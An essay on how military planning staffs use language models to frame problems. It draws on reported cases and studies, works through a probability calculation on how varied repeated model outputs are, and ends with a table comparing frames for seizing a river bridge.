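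The headquarters deals with military readiness, relations with an ally, policy and diplomacy, often at once and under different authorities. The planners asked models to define its roles, missions and functions. Each frame the models produced was coherent and sorted the tasks neatly, but each failed at a different point, usually because it made one role subordinate to another. Since a new frame took little effort, the planners could produce several, see where each failed and ask why. They concluded that no single frame would fit and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions, even though the result was structurally inconsistent.

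The planners looked for where each frame failed and learned from those failures, rather than asking the model for a draft and correcting it. A staff that had received only one of the frames might well have briefed it, since each looked defensible by itself. Denzel warns of this risk, having seen staffs act as if a model's coherent recommendation could replace a decision. He argues that models smooth over the places where a mission does not fit doctrine, so the commander may never learn of the misfit.

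His account is one practitioner's report of his own work. He does not give the number of frames, the prompts or the three roles. No other team tackled the same problem without a model, so the planners might have reached the same answer without one, only more slowly. He writes that the failures were not due to prompts or data, but does not explain how the planners ruled out those causes. If the models drew on the same doctrine, as he suggests they do, their frames could all have failed because of that doctrine, and a better single frame could have existed outside it.

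The planners were also well placed to do this. Denzel is a graduate of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies with long experience of operational planning, and the team knew its own headquarters. A planner has to know what the alliance with Japan requires to see that a tidy frame gives it too little weight. If the gap that Shin and colleagues report is real, a newly formed staff would get less from the same exercise.

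A brigade at a river cannot adopt the conclusion directly either. A permanent headquarters can keep three roles for years, but a brigade with one attack to make before dawn has to choose where to concentrate its effort. Denzel's broader argument fits the brigade better than his example does. He argues that a model cannot settle which aim should come first when resources run short, because the answer is not in the data. Only the commander can make that choice and take responsibility for it.

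### Better questions or the same templates

Three years earlier, some hoped that models would help planners ask better questions. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an experiment at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A volunteer team from Scale AI, where Tadross worked, built a model called Hermes and loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Students used it in an exercise about deterring an adversary without open war, while the team recorded their questions.

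The students asked about trade links, election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects, moving between a whole region and single countries. They also asked how the adversary fights. Jensen and Tadross report that this helped students find weak points in the adversary's position and refine their courses of action. In design terms, Hermes helped them frame the environment. It is much less clear whether it helped them frame the problem. In the two questions the article quotes, students asked what a joint blockade is and how a country employs its diesel submarines, which is information within a frame they already had.

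Jensen and Tadross call the work only an illustrative pilot. They publish no count of the questions and no comparison with students who worked without Hermes. They warn that an untrained user who relies only on a model's output risks confirmation bias. Their remedy is to teach officers to turn their assumptions into questions that could disprove them. For example, an officer would ask "What would make Bridge A useless to the division?" instead of "How do I seize Bridge A?"

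By 2026, some teachers of planning had become more worried about the opposite effect. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, argue that AI strengthens whichever way of thinking already structures a staff's planning. They expect AI to favour centre of gravity analysis, common in Britain and America, in which planners break an enemy down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities to find the decisive place to strike. This method suits software because it divides a problem into parts that a program can list and map.

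Sookermany and Slensvik contrast it with a German tradition, in which a commander recognises the decisive point as the fight develops, and a Soviet one, which puts sustained pressure on the enemy's whole system. The German tradition depends more on timing and judgment, and the Soviet one on coordination over a long period. They think much of this is hard to represent as data. Planners may then stop practising the skills that their tools cannot represent.

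Sookermany and Slensvik draw their evidence from teaching. Student teams that follow standard procedures often converge quickly on similar analyses and courses of action. When instructors push them to ask what keeps the adversary fighting or how its leaders see risk, their understanding of the situation often changes, and in several exercises the teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions. Sookermany and Slensvik do not say how many teams they watched or whether the different conclusions were better. They also do not attribute the convergence to AI. People and templates evidently produce it without AI, and the claim that models will make it worse is a prediction.

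The prediction is reasonable, and Denzel's description of models that force a mission into doctrinal categories supports it. But a planner can also change the template. An officer can ask a model to analyse the same enemy in the Soviet manner, and may get an answer that nobody on the staff could have written. Whether the staff takes that answer seriously depends on having people who understand why it differs. Sookermany and Slensvik mainly advise officers to learn to move between traditions and to ask whether a template fits before filling it in.

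### Whether several frames are really different

Denzel's method and the Norwegian advice both assume that a staff can get frames that differ in substance. A model will easily produce five frames, but they may all express the same idea in different words.

Some older research gives reason for doubt. Shin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas came up with ones similar in meaning to each other's. For a staff, this would mean that five officers who each consult the same model may produce less varied ideas than five who don't. Another study they cite, by Koivisto and Grassini in 2023, found that the chatbot's ideas were more varied and creative on average than people's, although the best ideas still came from people. Neither study concerned military problems, and both used models that are now old, so a staff can't apply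 their figures to its own tools.

A short calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose that each fresh request to a model has a 90 percent chance of returning some version of "attack Bridge A". Then:

chance that five requests include any other frame = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If the chance of the attack frame were only 60 percent per request, five requests would produce at least one other frame 92 percent of the time. The first model would need about 24 requests to reach the same likelihood. An officer with a 40 percent chance of thinking of another frame unaided is about as likely to produce one as five requests to the first model. These figures assume that the requests are independent. If nothing in the order or the model's training points to a particular frame, no number of requests will produce it.

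Asking for all five frames in one conversation may help, because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it, but it may only reword the same frame. Using models from different companies is another option, though the differences Payne saw in crisis games do not guarantee different readings of the same order.

Denzel's habit of looking for the point of failure gives the staff another way to tell a rival frame from a paraphrase. For the brigade, it might look like this:

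| Frame | Main effort | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Seize Bridge A by 06:00 | The assault on the battalion | The enemy destroys the bridge |
| Capture the Bridge A crossing before dawn | The assault on the battalion | The enemy destroys the bridge |
| Keep the enemy from destroying Bridge A | The explosives and the firing point | The bridge proves too weak for tanks |
| Open a route across the river for the division | Any site that engineers can prepare in time | The division cannot spare engineers or change its traffic plan |

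The first two frames differ only in wording, while the other two would send scouts and engineers to different places. A fifth frame, such as "enable the division's operations through coordinated action", would be hard to prove wrong because it is so vague.

Making the table takes perhaps fifteen minutes if at least one officer wrote down a frame before reading the model's. The table also gives the commander something to decide, such as whether to ask the division for engineers to repair Bridge B while the main attack on Bridge A goes ahead as ordered.
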